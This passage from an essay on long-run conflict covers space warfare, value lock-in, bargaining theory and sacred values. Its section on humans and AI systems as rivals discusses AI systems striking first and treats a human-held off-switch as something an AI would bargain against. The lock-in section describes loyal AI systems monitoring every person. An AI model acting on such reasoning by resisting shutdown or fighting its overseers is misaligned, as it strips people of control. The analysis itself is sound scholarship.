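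### How the balance changes with distance

Sandberg argued in 80,000 Hours' *Anders Sandberg on war in space, whether civilisations age* (2023) that war is likely at some scales and unlikely at others. In Earth orbit, everything is close together and moving fast, so missiles and debris are a serious danger. Someone on Mars is hard to hit because a missile takes months to arrive and the target can move. Better technology could make whole solar systems easy to reach, which could shift the advantage back to the attacker. At the largest scales, the expansion of space moves civilisations so far apart that no weapon can travel between them.

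Military analysts disagree about whether attackers or defenders have the advantage even in Earth orbit, where they can study real equipment. Goodman, in *Offensive Dominance in Space*, argues that better technology, logistics and tracking favour attackers and make conflict more likely. Townsend (2020), in *Strategic Choice and the Orbital Security Dilemma*, calls the belief in offence dominance a misperception that drives an arms race. According to an article in the magazine Inkstick, constellations of thousands of small satellites are shifting the balance decisively towards defence. This disagreement is a reason not to be very sure which side would have the advantage in a war between galaxies.

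The essay *Colder Wars* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from Millidge's. It compares interstellar war to the early Cold War, when some Americans wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it had many nuclear weapons. An attacker could send an asteroid or small moon towards an enemy planet from any direction, at a large fraction of light speed, and it would be very hard to see. Shattering it wouldn't help, because the same mass would still be heading for the planet at the same speed.

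Millidge would have the defender push the asteroid aside rather than shatter it. *Colder Wars* expects the attacker to mount lasers on the asteroid to fight off such attempts. Even if the lasers lost every exchange, the attack would succeed as long as the asteroid survived until impact. The essay acknowledges that it isn't clear which side has the advantage. It also mostly assumes that the defender lives on a planet, which Millidge agrees would be a terrible place to be.

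The disagreement about retaliation is more lasting. Torres doubted that the victim of an attack in space would know whom to punish, and *Colder Wars* describes how an attacker could stay hidden. After a nuclear explosion on Earth, scientists can analyse the fallout and trace the material to the country that made it. An interstellar attacker could use a comet from the victim's own outer solar system, or steal one from a third party who would then get the blame. Hidden attackers could be a serious problem within a galaxy full of factions, but an attacker in Andromeda would find it much harder to hide, because a bombardment lasting millions of years would be easy to trace.

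Distance also makes less difference within a galaxy. Millidge expects defence to have only a small advantage between neighboring stars, because an attacker's information is years out of date rather than millions of years. Settlers may not have even that advantage when they first arrive. Stone expects battles between spacecraft to favor the attacker, and thinks the first settlers of a system might need about 20 years to build even a simple Dyson swarm. If a rival arrived before they finished, the fight would probably be close.

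In a comment on Carlsmith's talk, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt put the chance of defence dominance at about 80 per cent. He argues that targets in space are far away and reaching them quickly takes a lot of resources, so whoever gets to them first can protect them with a small fraction of what they contain. He says he could be wrong if the most efficient large structures are too slow to dodge, since defence would then mean giving them up, or if some weapons could start a chain reaction, for example by making stars explode.

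Vacuum decay would be the worst of these. In some physical theories, empty space can collapse into a more stable state, which would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. Greenblatt puts the chance that a civilisation could trigger this at around 40 per cent, based on what well-informed people have told him. He doesn't count it against defence dominance, because he uses the term to mean that owners can easily protect resources from someone who wants to take them, and vacuum decay wouldn't give anyone resources.

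That definition covers a rival that wants more paperclips, but not one that would rather destroy the universe than let its present inhabitants keep it. Stone uses made-up numbers to show how few such rivals it would take. If people settled a billion star systems and each system had a one-in-a-million chance of triggering such a disaster, we should expect about 1,000 triggers. The calculation assumes that the systems act independently and that the disaster is physically possible. Sandberg adds that the expansion of space would keep even vacuum decay from reaching everyone.

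### What strong defences would protect

If every galaxy is almost impossible to conquer, outsiders cannot rescue the people inside one. A reader of Stone's account gives the example of a civilisation that learns of a regime practising endless torture. The civilisation would have strong reason to launch a just war against the regime but could not win.

Tomasik's animal welfarists would be in the same position if the deep ecologists held a well-defended galaxy full of wild animals. The welfarists could neither free the animals nor credibly threaten to. The more the two sides would lose by fighting, the wider the range of settlements both would prefer to war, so the ecologists could keep nearly everything. The welfarists would have to offer them something in return for change.

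Stone thinks that if billions of independent civilisations spread through the galaxy, some of them are practically certain to do terrible things. Strong defences would make this future more peaceful, but would also make its worst parts permanent. Someone who mainly wants to reduce suffering might therefore hope for slightly weaker defences, though those would also help cruel regimes conquer kinder ones.

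### Winning before anyone can resist

The fighting could also end if a single power takes control while everyone is still within reach. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a world with a single decision-making agency at the highest level a "singleton". That agency could be a dictator, a machine or a democratic world government, and if it keeps its values forever, it has locked them in.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and lock-in*, argue that artificial general intelligence would make it technically possible for an institution to pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They don't claim that anyone will want to build such an institution.

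Assadi's case for lock-in relied on error correction and on restoring earlier versions of a machine. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Forethought's edition of the report, describes how an institution facing a new kind of decision could start a fresh copy of an AI that held the original values and ask for the copy's judgment.

Several copies with slightly different experiences could also vote. If each of nine copies had a 10 per cent chance of judging wrongly, and their errors were independent, the majority would be wrong less than once in 1,000 decisions. Voting wouldn't help if the same argument misled all of them. A very cautious institution might then ban the argument, or even stop philosophical research.

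The institution would also have to stop rivals from arising. The report assumes that the institution already dominates the world's economy and armed forces, so it could build enough loyal AI systems to far outnumber both people and disloyal machines. In principle, it could replace the whole population with these systems, though the report says stability would not require this. A less extreme option would be to assign a loyal AI system to watch each person.

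According to the report, renting computers with roughly the power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour in 2022. At that price, using them to watch one person all year would cost about $88,000. Computing has historically become between 6 and 300 times cheaper every decade, and even at the slowest rate the annual cost would fall to about $400 after 30 years.

Less surveillance would probably be enough. The institution would mainly have to stop others from building dangerous weapons and from leaving for places it didn't control, where they could grow into a threat. The second danger would disappear once the institution's colonies held everything within reach. The report's main exception is an alien civilisation, which might already be at least as strong as the institution when they met.

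Torres argued that no government could keep the peace in space because its police would arrive too late. With lock-in, each colony could carry its own copy of the institution's values and enforce them locally, without waiting for help from Earth. Two colonies that had developed different methods over millions of years could settle their differences with a procedure written before they left. Like Shulman's plan for the Eudaimonians, this works only if later minds still interpret their instructions as the designers intended.

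Stone describes three stages at which one side could win. The first is a contest for control of Earth, probably through advanced AI. If nobody wins, the contest moves to the Sun's energy and then to the rest of the galaxy. He guesses that the first stage has about a 70 per cent chance of settling the long-run future and the second about 30 per cent, with almost nothing left for the third. He thinks too many powers would be strong enough to resist by the third stage.

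A small lead could be decisive in the second stage because solar collectors can power the construction of more collectors. In a scenario Stone describes, an actor spends $500 million to start the process. After four years, its collectors cover 80 times their original area, so a rival who started then would need to spend $40 billion to catch up. Even a thousandth of a complete swarm would supply about 20 billion times as much power as humanity uses today.

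Some readers doubt that anyone would get such a lead. One argued that if a one-year delay were so damaging, no capable power would wait a year before starting. Another said that the technology hardly exists yet, and that the enormous effort to develop it would be impossible to hide. Both objections make a secret victory less likely, but they don't rule out an open race that someone wins by a small margin.

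An early victory would make war a very small part of the future. A struggle over Earth or the Sun might last years or decades, after which no one would be able to fight the winner. War would also be a small part of the future, though not as small, if many powers survived and each became impossible to dislodge. Wiblin expects the division of the universe to depend almost entirely on a land grab lasting a few million years.

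But the reasons such a war would be short also make it more dangerous. The loser of an ordinary war can recover or wait for a better opportunity, but if the winner's values will last forever, there is no second chance. The prize is then the difference between the whole future under one set of values and under the other. As in Dai's contest for 100 galaxies, it would be far larger than anything the rivals owned, so they would use everything they had. They would also have reason to strike before a rival moved too far ahead, or to hurry into the kind of wasteful settlement race that Hanson fears.

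A war that ruined the Earth would destroy almost nothing on a cosmic scale, because it would leave the stars untouched, but it could be the worst war in history for the people alive at the time. It would also give control of the future to whichever side was best at winning quickly, whatever its values.

The powers could create a singleton without fighting. *AGI and Lock-in* considers a case where a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agree to do so. They would have to decide in advance whose values it should preserve and which of its rules later generations could change. A side that expected to win outright would have less reason to join, but it might still prefer a secure share of the future to a gamble on all of it.

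## Whether rivals can know each other's strength and keep their promises

Fearon traced war between rational rivals to private information and commitment problems, and how long a war would last depends on which of these caused it. Rivals learn who is stronger by fighting, which suggests that a war over private information should end once they have learned enough. A war over a commitment problem may continue until one side can no longer fight, because fighting doesn't make promises more believable.

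### Why weak sides claim to be strong

Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 1, and each would lose 0.1 by fighting a war, whoever won. B knows whether it is strong, with a 70 per cent chance of winning, or weak, with a 40 per cent chance. A strong B would refuse any share below 0.6, and a weak B would refuse any share below 0.3. B can announce that it is strong, but a weak B would announce the same thing to gain an extra 0.3, so A learns nothing from the announcement.

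Suppose A makes one final offer. If A offers 0.6, B always accepts and A keeps 0.4. If A offers 0.3, a weak B accepts and A keeps 0.7, but a strong B fights and A expects only 0.2. If A thinks both types are equally likely, the low offer is worth 0.45 on average, which is more than the 0.4 A could keep safely. A therefore rationally makes the low offer, knowing that it will lead to war half the time.

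A mediator could prevent this war by proposing that B get 0.6 whatever its strength. A would accept the remaining 0.4 because it expects only 0.35 from fighting. But if A thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that B is weak, it expects 0.44 from fighting and would refuse. In that case no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace, because a strong B must get at least 0.6 and a weak B would pretend to be strong if it could get the same share without any risk of war.

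This difficulty arises only when the secrets are about military strength. If both sides know who would probably win, and the only secret is how much each would suffer in a war, a mediator can propose dividing the prize in proportion to strength. Baliga and Sjöström explain that, provided neither side is risk-seeking, each prefers this division to war, however much or little it would suffer. Two creeds could therefore find a safe compromise even if they were unsure of each other's fervour, as long as they knew each other's military strength.

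Doubts about a rival's aims are more dangerous when striking first is an advantage. Baliga and Sjöström describe a "Hobbesian trap" in which two sides both prefer peace, but each suspects the other might be one of the few who would attack regardless. The types who would lose least by attacking do so as a precaution. This gives slightly more peaceful types a reason to attack too, and under some conditions this continues until every type attacks. A small chance that a neighbour is like Carlsmith's locusts could be enough to start this process.

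### How long it takes to learn who is strong

The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars start when the two sides disagree about their relative strength, and that fighting gradually makes them more realistic about it. If they can also negotiate during the war, they might seem likely to agree very quickly. If only a strong B would refuse 0.3, a refusal would show A that B is strong, and A should then offer 0.6 at once. A weak B can foresee this, so it refuses 0.3 as well. If A can make a new offer every day, it therefore gains almost nothing by starting low.

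According to the Coase conjecture, a monopolist can't keep its price high because buyers expect it to cut the price soon. Fearon argued in 2013 that the same logic would end a war almost immediately if the two sides could sign a binding settlement.

In *Long Wars*, Baliga and Sjöström (2023) found that it might not. In their model of a war between A and B, either side may collapse at any moment, and the survivor then keeps everything for good. A weak B is more likely to collapse than a strong one. A can make offers as often as it likes, and any deal is binding.

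The following numbers give B the same minimum shares as before. During the war each side gets 40 per cent of normal output. A collapses at a rate of 10 per cent a year, a strong B at 5 per cent and a weak B at 25 per cent. Both sides discount the future at 5 per cent a year. Fighting to the end is worth as much to a strong B as a permanent share of

(0.05 × 0.4 + 0.10) / (0.10 + 0.05 + 0.05) = 0.6

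The denominator is the sum of A's collapse rate, B's collapse rate and the discount rate. If B is weak, the denominator is 0.4, so the result is 0.3. The same kind of calculation for A gives 0.675 against a weak B and 0.35 against a strong B.

If A thinks B is equally likely to be strong or weak, fighting to the end is worth about 0.51 to A, more than the 0.4 it would keep after giving B 0.6. A therefore won't offer 0.6 yet, however quickly it can make offers. A weak B can pretend to be strong by refusing any offer much below 0.6. A learns about B's strength mainly from seeing that B hasn't collapsed, because a weak B is more likely to have collapsed the longer the war lasts.

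A is ready to offer 0.6 once it thinks the chance that B is weak has fallen to about 15 per cent. In the equilibrium that Baliga and Sjöström construct, this takes about 8.5 years. If B is strong, there is about a 28 per cent chance that neither side has been defeated by then. The model may have other equilibria with shorter wars, but in all of them a strong B has at least a 54 per cent chance of fighting for a year or more.

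Outside help can make the war longer. Suppose an ally's training would cut a weak B's collapse rate from 25 to 12 per cent. A would have less to gain from fighting a weak B, but A would also take longer to find out which type it faced, and the wait would grow to about 12 years. Cutting the rate to 8 per cent would instead end the war at once, because even a weak B would be too hard to beat. Baliga and Sjöström conclude that support for a weak side has to be overwhelming to be sure of helping it. A distant civilisation that gave only modest help against an aggressor might therefore prolong the war it wanted to stop.

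The model can apply to any timescale. If the collapse rates and the discount rate were all a million times lower, as they might be for very patient civilisations behind strong defences, the war would take 8.5 million years to reach a settlement. Patience lengthens the war even if the collapse rates stay the same. With a discount rate of 1 per cent instead of 5, A would wait about 17 years.

Even so, A would not hold back the higher offer forever, because it keeps learning about B's strength for as long as B survives. If A began the war 99 per cent sure that B was weak, it would still make the higher offer after about 32 years. Wars caused by private information could therefore take up a large share of the future only if learning was extraordinarily slow or if new uncertainties kept arising. Baliga and Sjöström think history has often followed a cycle in which the two sides' estimates of their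 strength drift apart again after a period of peace and cause another war. Rivals who kept inventing weapons in secret would keep creating this uncertainty, but Millidge's two galaxies would create much less because they have nothing important left to invent.

### When the balance of power is about to change

Two sides that know everything about each other can still go to war. Powell argued in 2006 that private information often explains long wars poorly, and that large, rapid shifts in power can lead to war by making promises worthless.

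Suppose both sides know that A would win a war with probability 0.7 if it fought now, but only 0.3 from the next period on. They divide an output of 1 in each of N periods. A war would destroy 20 per cent of the output in every period and permanently settle who owns the rest. If A fights now, it expects 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 per period, or 0.56N in total.

B can try to avert war by giving A all of the first period's output. From the second period on, A could expect only 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 per period from fighting, so B has no reason to give A more than that, whatever B promised before. A therefore gets at most 1 + 0.24(N − 1) from peace.

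| Number of periods | A's value of fighting now | Most A can get in peace | Output a war destroys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 1.12 | 1.24 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 1.68 | 1.48 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 5.60 | 3.16 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 56.00 | 24.76 | 20.0 |

Peace holds when there are two periods and fails when there are three or more. With three periods, B expects only 0.72 from a war, so it would rather give A the 1.68 that A demands and keep the other 1.32. But B would have to hand over 0.68 of the 1.68 after the first period, and A knows that B will then give up only 0.48. Better spies or more honest diplomats wouldn't prevent the war, because neither side is mistaken about anything.

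The figure of 0.24 depends on B having all the bargaining power later. If A could make the offers instead, it would get 0.44 per period, the most that B would give up to avoid a war. Peace would then hold for four periods and fail for five or more. Even then, A will fight if the future is long enough and its chance of winning is about to fall by more than 25 percentage points. That threshold rises with the share of output a war destroys, and if a war destroys half, no fall would be large enough to make A fight.

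The speed of the change matters as much as its size. Suppose the future lasts 100 periods and A's chance of winning falls by half a percentage point per period until it reaches 30 per cent. B can then compensate A for each small loss as it happens, so peace holds throughout. B has to give A about 96 per cent of the first period's output and gradually less after that.

Paying a rival not to attack can make that rival more powerful. Baliga and Sjöström call this "Ethelred's trap", after the English king who tried to buy off Danish invaders with money that made them more dangerous. They note that a series of small, short-term payments can sometimes avoid the trap if power grows smoothly with wealth. Rivals dividing up space would face a severe form of this trap, because every galaxy one side concedes would give the other more energy for weapons.

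### Whether a longer future makes peace easier

In the table, A chooses war because the future is long. Garfinkel and Skaperdas argued in 2000 that a longer future can make war more likely even between sides whose power isn't about to change. McBride and Skaperdas give a simple model of this in *Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future* (2009). Two equally strong sides share a prize in every period. They can agree on a division for now, but they can't enforce an agreement to disarm, so each spends e on arms in every period of peace. A war causes a one-time loss of D. The loser can never fight again, so the winner takes the whole prize from then on and no longer needs arms.

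If δ is the probability that there will be another period, the expected number of later periods is δ/(1 − δ). The two sides prefer to settle only if

D ≥ 2e × δ/(1 − δ)

The left side is what a war would destroy, and the right side is what both rivals would spend on arms over the rest of a lasting peace. As δ approaches 1, the right side grows without limit. It grows even faster if the rivals can choose how much to arm, because they arm more heavily when there is more of the future to win. In one of McBride and Skaperdas's examples, raising δ from 0.9 to 0.95 more than doubles the spending on arms.

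McBride and Skaperdas tested the idea on 72 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. They gave each pair of students 100 points to divide per round. If both chose to split the points, each kept 20 per round after a fee of 30. If either chose to flip a coin, the winner got 40 in the first round and 100 in each later one, while the loser lost 30 in the first round and got nothing in later ones. After each round, the game continued with a fixed probability, which the students knew when they chose.

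| Chance of another round | Expected points from splitting | Expected points from flipping | Choices to flip | Pairs who both chose to split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 | 27% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 55 | 63% | 13% |
| 0.75 | 80 | 155 | 66% | 8% |

About two thirds of the students broadly followed the prediction, flipping more when the game was likely to continue. The experiment shows that people respond to these incentives when an experimenter sets them up, but it doesn't show that real rivals face them. The students couldn't talk, propose a different division or refuse to pay for arms.

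McBride and Skaperdas cite the First World War as evidence from real wars. Once the armies were stuck in trenches, each side knew much about the other's strength and the cost of continuing, yet both fought on. McBride and Skaperdas suggest that each side still wanted a dominant position that would last long after the war. They give a similar reason for the Allies' refusal to settle with a nearly beaten Germany and Japan in the Second World War. Civil wars since then have lasted more than seven years on average, and they think both sides should know each other's strength by that point. Their explanation is plausible, but *Long Wars* weakens the inference, since private information can also keep a war going for years.

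The political scientist Robert Axelrod reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), where he argued that rivals who expect to meet again have a reason to cooperate. His main example is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. Suppose each player cooperates until the other defects, and then defects forever. If δ is the chance of another round, cooperating is worth 3/(1 − δ) and defecting now is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ), so cooperating is at least as good when δ is 0.5 or more. With the same chance of another round, flipping the coin was the better choice for McBride and Skaperdas's students.

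The results differ partly because a cheated player in Axelrod's game stays as strong as before and can punish the cheater in every later round, while the loser of a war in McBride and Skaperdas's model can never punish anyone. Peace also requires constant arming in their model, whereas it takes no resources to maintain in Axelrod's game. McBride and Skaperdas acknowledge that both cooperation and war may be stable in some settings, and that rivals with a long future have more reason to build courts or other institutions that could enforce disarmament.

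Which result applies to the long-run future may depend on how far space settlement has gone. In a struggle for control of Earth or the Sun, one side might eliminate the other permanently, so a longer future would make attacking more tempting. If rivals later hold well-defended galaxies, a beaten attacker or a cheated partner would usually survive to retaliate. Axelrod's reasoning would then fit better, unless the defences used up a large share of each galaxy's output.

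### Humans and AI systems as rivals

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein argues that information failures and commitment problems are especially likely between humans and AI systems. He considers systems that are roughly as powerful as humans and have goals that conflict with ours. Far more powerful systems would have little need to bargain with us.

Human armies can study each other's weapons and earlier wars, but there has never been a war between humans and AI systems, and nobody knows how to convert an AI system's score on a multiple-choice test into its chance of victory. Uncertainty alone wouldn't rule out a deal, because both sides might be uncertain in the same way. But Goldstein expects the two sides to disagree about the odds. They may analyse evidence differently, and people who think AI systems can never be more than docile tools may put humanity's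 chance of winning at 100%.

In the example of shifting power, humanity would be A, the side that is stronger now but expects to become weaker. Goldstein gives three reasons to expect a shift: developers keep making AI systems more capable by using more data and computing power, some abilities appear suddenly, and AI systems may increasingly improve other AI systems. He compares humanity's temptation to attack before the shift to Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which aimed to stop Iraq from getting nuclear weapons. The AI side might anticipate such an attack and strike first.

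Some of the most obvious compromises would shift power. Letting humans keep an off-switch would weaken an AI system in every later negotiation, and letting the system improve itself would weaken the humans. Goldstein therefore suggests capping the growth of AI capabilities. Slowing that growth could help even if people can't stop it, because rivals may be able to bargain through many small shifts in power when one large shift would lead to war.

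Goldstein's other concern is how far a war would escalate once it began. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that people can often coordinate without talking by choosing an option that stands out, which he called a focal point. When several people are offered a prize for naming the same positive number, many choose 1. Enemies limit wars in a similar way by stopping at a coastline, sparing civilians or avoiding nuclear weapons.

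In Goldstein's version of this problem, each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if both fight without limits. A side that fights without limits against a restrained enemy gets 0.3, and the restrained side gets nothing. Each side can expect to do better by holding back only if it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same.

Shared customs make that confidence possible between human armies, but AI systems may have no civilians, cities or territory. Humans would then have nothing comparable to spare in return for the safety of their own cities. Data centres may also be in those cities, so any attack on them would kill people. Goldstein mentions the physicist Leo Szilard's proposal to publish a "price list" that matches each possible loss of one's own to an enemy loss. A list could match each human city to a cluster of computers, for example, but both sides would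 have to agree that the losses were equivalent.

One reader of *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein's online introduction to the paper, objected that all humans were unlikely to be on one side and all AI systems on the other. Goldstein replied that his argument requires only that one system, or several acting together, become powerful enough to compete with states. Another reader compared a dangerous AI to a hurricane or an asteroid, with which nobody can negotiate. If that is right, Fearon's puzzle doesn't arise, because no deal was possible.

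A third reader of the paper doubted that "human level" covers a wide range of AI capabilities. If AI systems pass through that range in a few months, they and humans may have little time to fight as near-equals. But such a fast shift in power would also give humans the strongest reason to attack early.

Other writers expect less conflict. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that powerful agents with clashing goals usually end up cooperating, avoiding each other or ignoring each other. It draws partly on examples from nature and argues that there is no reason to expect humans and AI systems to be different. Goldstein's argument gives a reason to expect a difference. Animals that live alongside each other have had a long time to adapt, and they don't usually become many times stronger within a few years.

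### Whether more capable agents would escape

Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, ask when advanced AI systems would be intelligent enough to see that war is wasteful and avoid it. They call a conflict costly if everyone involved would have preferred some other outcome. An earlier article in the same series, *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, states the main condition for such a conflict, which is that systems capable enough to fight it are not also capable enough to avoid it.

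In the example of shifting power, B needed a way to bind itself in advance to give A at least 0.34 in each of the last two periods. Intelligence alone would not have helped, because once B was the stronger side, it would have had no reason to give A more than 0.24. Clifton and colleagues give a similar case in their article for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies how AI could cause great suffering. Two countries toss a coin for a holy site that they cannot divide. Unless the loser has committed itself to accept the result, it has no more reason to give up the site after the toss than before.

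AI systems might be better than people at judging each other's strength and keeping their promises. Two of them could merge into one system that pursues a compromise between their values, which is called a values handshake. They could also build a third system to carry out the deal, after both had inspected it. An AI could also prove its intentions by showing its rival its code, which a human leader cannot do.

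Strength is harder to prove safely. *Long Wars* mentions rebels who could prove that they are well funded by naming their donors, but the government could then cut off the money. An AI that revealed its code or weapons to prove its strength might also show its enemy where to attack. Very capable rivals would need ways to prove one fact without revealing others, and it's unclear whether they could always find them.

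Suppose rivals knew each other's strength and could make binding promises. Clifton and colleagues point out that peaceful equilibria would then exist unless the sides' preferences were completely opposed, but that the sides could still fail to coordinate on one.

### Committing too early

Binding promises can preserve a peace, but a side can also use them to demand more. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, each side can try to make an irrevocable claim, and the two sides fight if both succeed.

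In the earlier example from Fearon's model, the prize is worth 1, A has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 0.2 by fighting. Flexible rivals would divide the prize 0.6 to 0.4. But each side might be able to bind itself to fight unless it gets a larger share, 0.75 for A and 0.55 for B. If only one side does this, the other does best to accept what is left. If both do it, their demands add up to 1.3, which is more than the whole prize, so they fight, and A gets 0.4 and B gets 0.2 on average.

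If neither can see what the other has done, there is one equilibrium in which each commits itself three quarters of the time, and war follows in about 56 per cent of cases. On average A gets about 0.49 and B about 0.29, so both do worse than if neither could commit.

If rivals can see each other's commitments, the first to commit can get its way, because the other must then give in or fight. Each side therefore has a reason to commit before it has learned much about its rival. People who study advanced AI call this a commitment race. Intelligence could make it worse. A side that is good at predicting its rival's commitments may give in to demands the rival hasn't made yet, so it might prefer to commit before working out what its rival will do.

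A human leader who regrets an ultimatum can usually back down with some loss of face, but a machine that had rewritten its goals to prefer war to any share below 0.75 might be unable to. Two such machines could both understand that they had made a mistake and still have no deal that both would accept. Unlike a war over private information, their war would not end when they learned each other's true strength. It could last until one side was unable to fight, which might take a very long time if space favours defenders.

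This danger is greatest if commitments are easy to make and impossible to undo. Rivals might avoid the clash by making their commitments depend on each other's, but both would need to think of this before either committed rashly.

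## Whether contested values can be divided

Fearon's bargaining range exists only if the sides can divide the prize or pay each other for it. Land and money are easy to divide. It is less clear how two religions could divide a holy city, or how people who think a practice is evil could agree to tolerate half of it. If no such deal is possible, rivals with opposed values may fight in situations where they would have shared if they had only wanted the same goods.

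Some political scientists think indivisible prizes are common. Powell cites Hassner, who argues that people often see sacred places as inherently indivisible, and Monica Toft, who explains ethnic violence by the indivisibility of territory. Goddard thinks whether a prize is divisible depends on how each side justifies its claim during the bargaining. Hassner also argues that land comes to seem less divisible the longer people dispute it. If so, a conflict could become harder to settle the longer it lasts.

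### Drawing lots instead of fighting

Powell's case that these are really commitment problems starts by comparing war with drawing lots. Suppose A and B both want a temple that only one of them can hold. A would win a war with probability p, and the war would destroy a share d of the temple's value. The two sides could also draw lots at the same odds:

- War is worth p(1 − d) to A and (1 − p)(1 − d) to B.
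- The draw is worth p to A and 1 − p to B.

Suppose A has a 60% chance of winning a war (p = 0.6) and the war would destroy 20% of what is at stake (d = 0.2). War is then worth 0.48 of the full prize to A and 0.32 to B, while a random draw with the same odds is worth 0.6 and 0.4. Both prefer the draw, and this holds for any odds as long as war destroys something they value.

The loser of the draw may not accept the result, as with the coin toss for a holy site. A war would still be worth 0.48 to A if A lost the draw, and 0.32 to B if B lost. Powell compares the draw to binding arbitration, which saves two companies the expense of a trial only if the loser can't go to court anyway.

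One remedy would be for each side to leave a deposit with a third party and forfeit it if it broke the agreement. B would have to value its deposit at more than 0.32 of the temple, and A would have to value its own at more than 0.48. But a movement that cares only about the temple has nothing else it would mind losing, so no deposit would deter it, and no one could buy out its claim.

Powell's argument also assumes that losing a draw and losing a war are the same outcome. A believer may think it a sin to hand over the temple but only a misfortune to lose it in battle. Let g be how much worse it is to hand the temple over than to lose it by force, again as a share of the temple's value. The draw's values to A and B then add up to 1 − g, whatever its odds, while the values of war add up to 0.8. If g is greater than 0.2, no odds can make both sides prefer the draw, even if both would keep their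 word.

Indivisibility reduces to a commitment problem for agents who judge only outcomes, but not always for agents who also judge their own acts. Tomasik's animal welfarists could belong to either group. A welfarist who cares only about how many animals suffer should welcome a treaty that halves the number, but one who thinks signing would make her complicit in the remaining suffering might rather fight and lose than sign it.

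### When money makes a deal worse

A sacred value is one that its holder refuses to trade for money or other material goods. *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007) surveyed 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students to find out how people with such values respond to compromise. Half of the students identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

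Each participant read a hypothetical peace deal that required a painful compromise. A random third read only the basic deal. Another third read the same deal with a material benefit added, and the rest read it with a symbolic concession by the other side. The table gives one example for each group.

| Group | Basic compromise | Material benefit | Symbolic concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlers | Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank | The US pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return |
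| Refugees | Palestinians give up their right to return to homes in Israel | The US and EU pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |
| Students | Palestinians recognise the Jewish people's sacred right to Israel | Israel pays Palestine $1 billion a year for 10 years | Israel recognises the Palestinians' right to a state and apologises for past wrongs |

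Ginges and colleagues counted a value as sacred if the participant would not compromise on it however much their people would gain. By this test, 46 per cent of the settlers held the land sacred, 54 per cent of the students held both Jerusalem and the right of return sacred, and around 80 per cent of the refugees held the right of return sacred. The material benefit made participants with sacred values angrier and more inclined to support violence against the deal. It had the opposite effect on the other participants, although they also opposed compromise.

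In a second experiment with settlers, the added benefit was a life of peace and prosperity without the threat of war or terrorism, instead of money. This also backfired, even though Fearon's case for settling rests on avoiding the losses of war.

Symbolic concessions had the opposite effect. They roughly halved the odds that a student with sacred values would express intense anger and disgust, and the odds that a refugee with sacred values would report joy at hearing of a suicide attack. Among settlers, the odds of intense support for a violent response fell by three quarters. If one settler in five would otherwise have expressed such support, about one in 17 still would. The results for violence were less consistent than those for anger. On average, support for violence fell clearly among refugees but only marginally among settlers, and Ginges and colleagues report no such fall among students.

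The concessions seem to have worked because the other side also gave up something sacred. They did not seem to work by making the deal more credible, since participants were no more confident that the two sides would carry it out peacefully. In a 2006 interview that Ginges and colleagues quote, the Hamas spokesman Ghazi Hamad asked for an Israeli apology for 1948 before any negotiation over the right of return. Isaac Ben Israel, a retired Israeli general, said that Israel could deal with Hamas once it recognised Israel's right to exist as a Jewish state. *Sacred barriers to conflict resolution* (Atran, Axelrod and Davis, 2007) similarly suggests that settling such quarrels may require each side to acknowledge what matters most to the other.

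The deals were hypothetical, so no settler left a home, no refugee received a payment, and participants lost nothing by refusing. Some psychologists have argued that many supposedly sacred values are "pseudosacred", meaning that people give them up when offered enough in return. The offers in the table were too small to rule this out. A billion dollars a year would have been only about $140 for each Israeli. Another offer would have compensated every Palestinian family for a lost homeland with $1,000 a year for ten years, which is more generous but still far from life-changing.

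### Devoted actors

Atran and others later used the term "devoted actors" for people who treat the issues in a conflict as sacred. In *Sacred values in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict*, Sheikh, Ginges and Atran list further studies in which material incentives backfired. These studies covered Iran's nuclear programme, Islamic law in Indonesia, and the disputes between Hindus and Muslims over Kashmir and the Babri mosque, so the effect is not limited to Israelis and Palestinians.

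Sheikh and colleagues also tested whether devoted actors respond less to other people's opinions. They asked 1,200 Palestinian adults to rank eight values, including control over the borders and airspace of a future state. People who held this control sacred ranked it about the same whether or not the interviewer had first mentioned Palestinian support for it or Israeli opposition to it. Those who did not hold it sacred ranked it nearly two places below the average of the other values when the interviewer mentioned neither, one place below after hearing of Palestinian support, and about half a place below after hearing of Israeli opposition. Hearing of Israeli opposition seems to have made this second group value control more.

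This result is fragile. Only 16 per cent of the sample, about 38 people in each group of 240, did not hold the issue sacred. Reminders about a different issue, the right of return, also raised the ranking by 0.8 to 0.9 of a place. The whole statistical model accounted for only 1.4 per cent of the variation in the answers.

In a second study, Sheikh and colleagues tested whether sacred values keep people from leaving a conflict. They asked 555 Palestinians aged 11 to 19 to imagine an Israeli invasion and a chance to make the pilgrimage to Mecca instead of staying to resist. Of those who considered Jerusalem, the right of return and the refusal to recognise Israel all sacred, 75 per cent turned down the pilgrimage, compared with 61 per cent of the others. When the alternative was training abroad that would help their country, the figures were 65 and 56 per cent. These differences are real,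 but most of the others also chose to stay in both scenarios.

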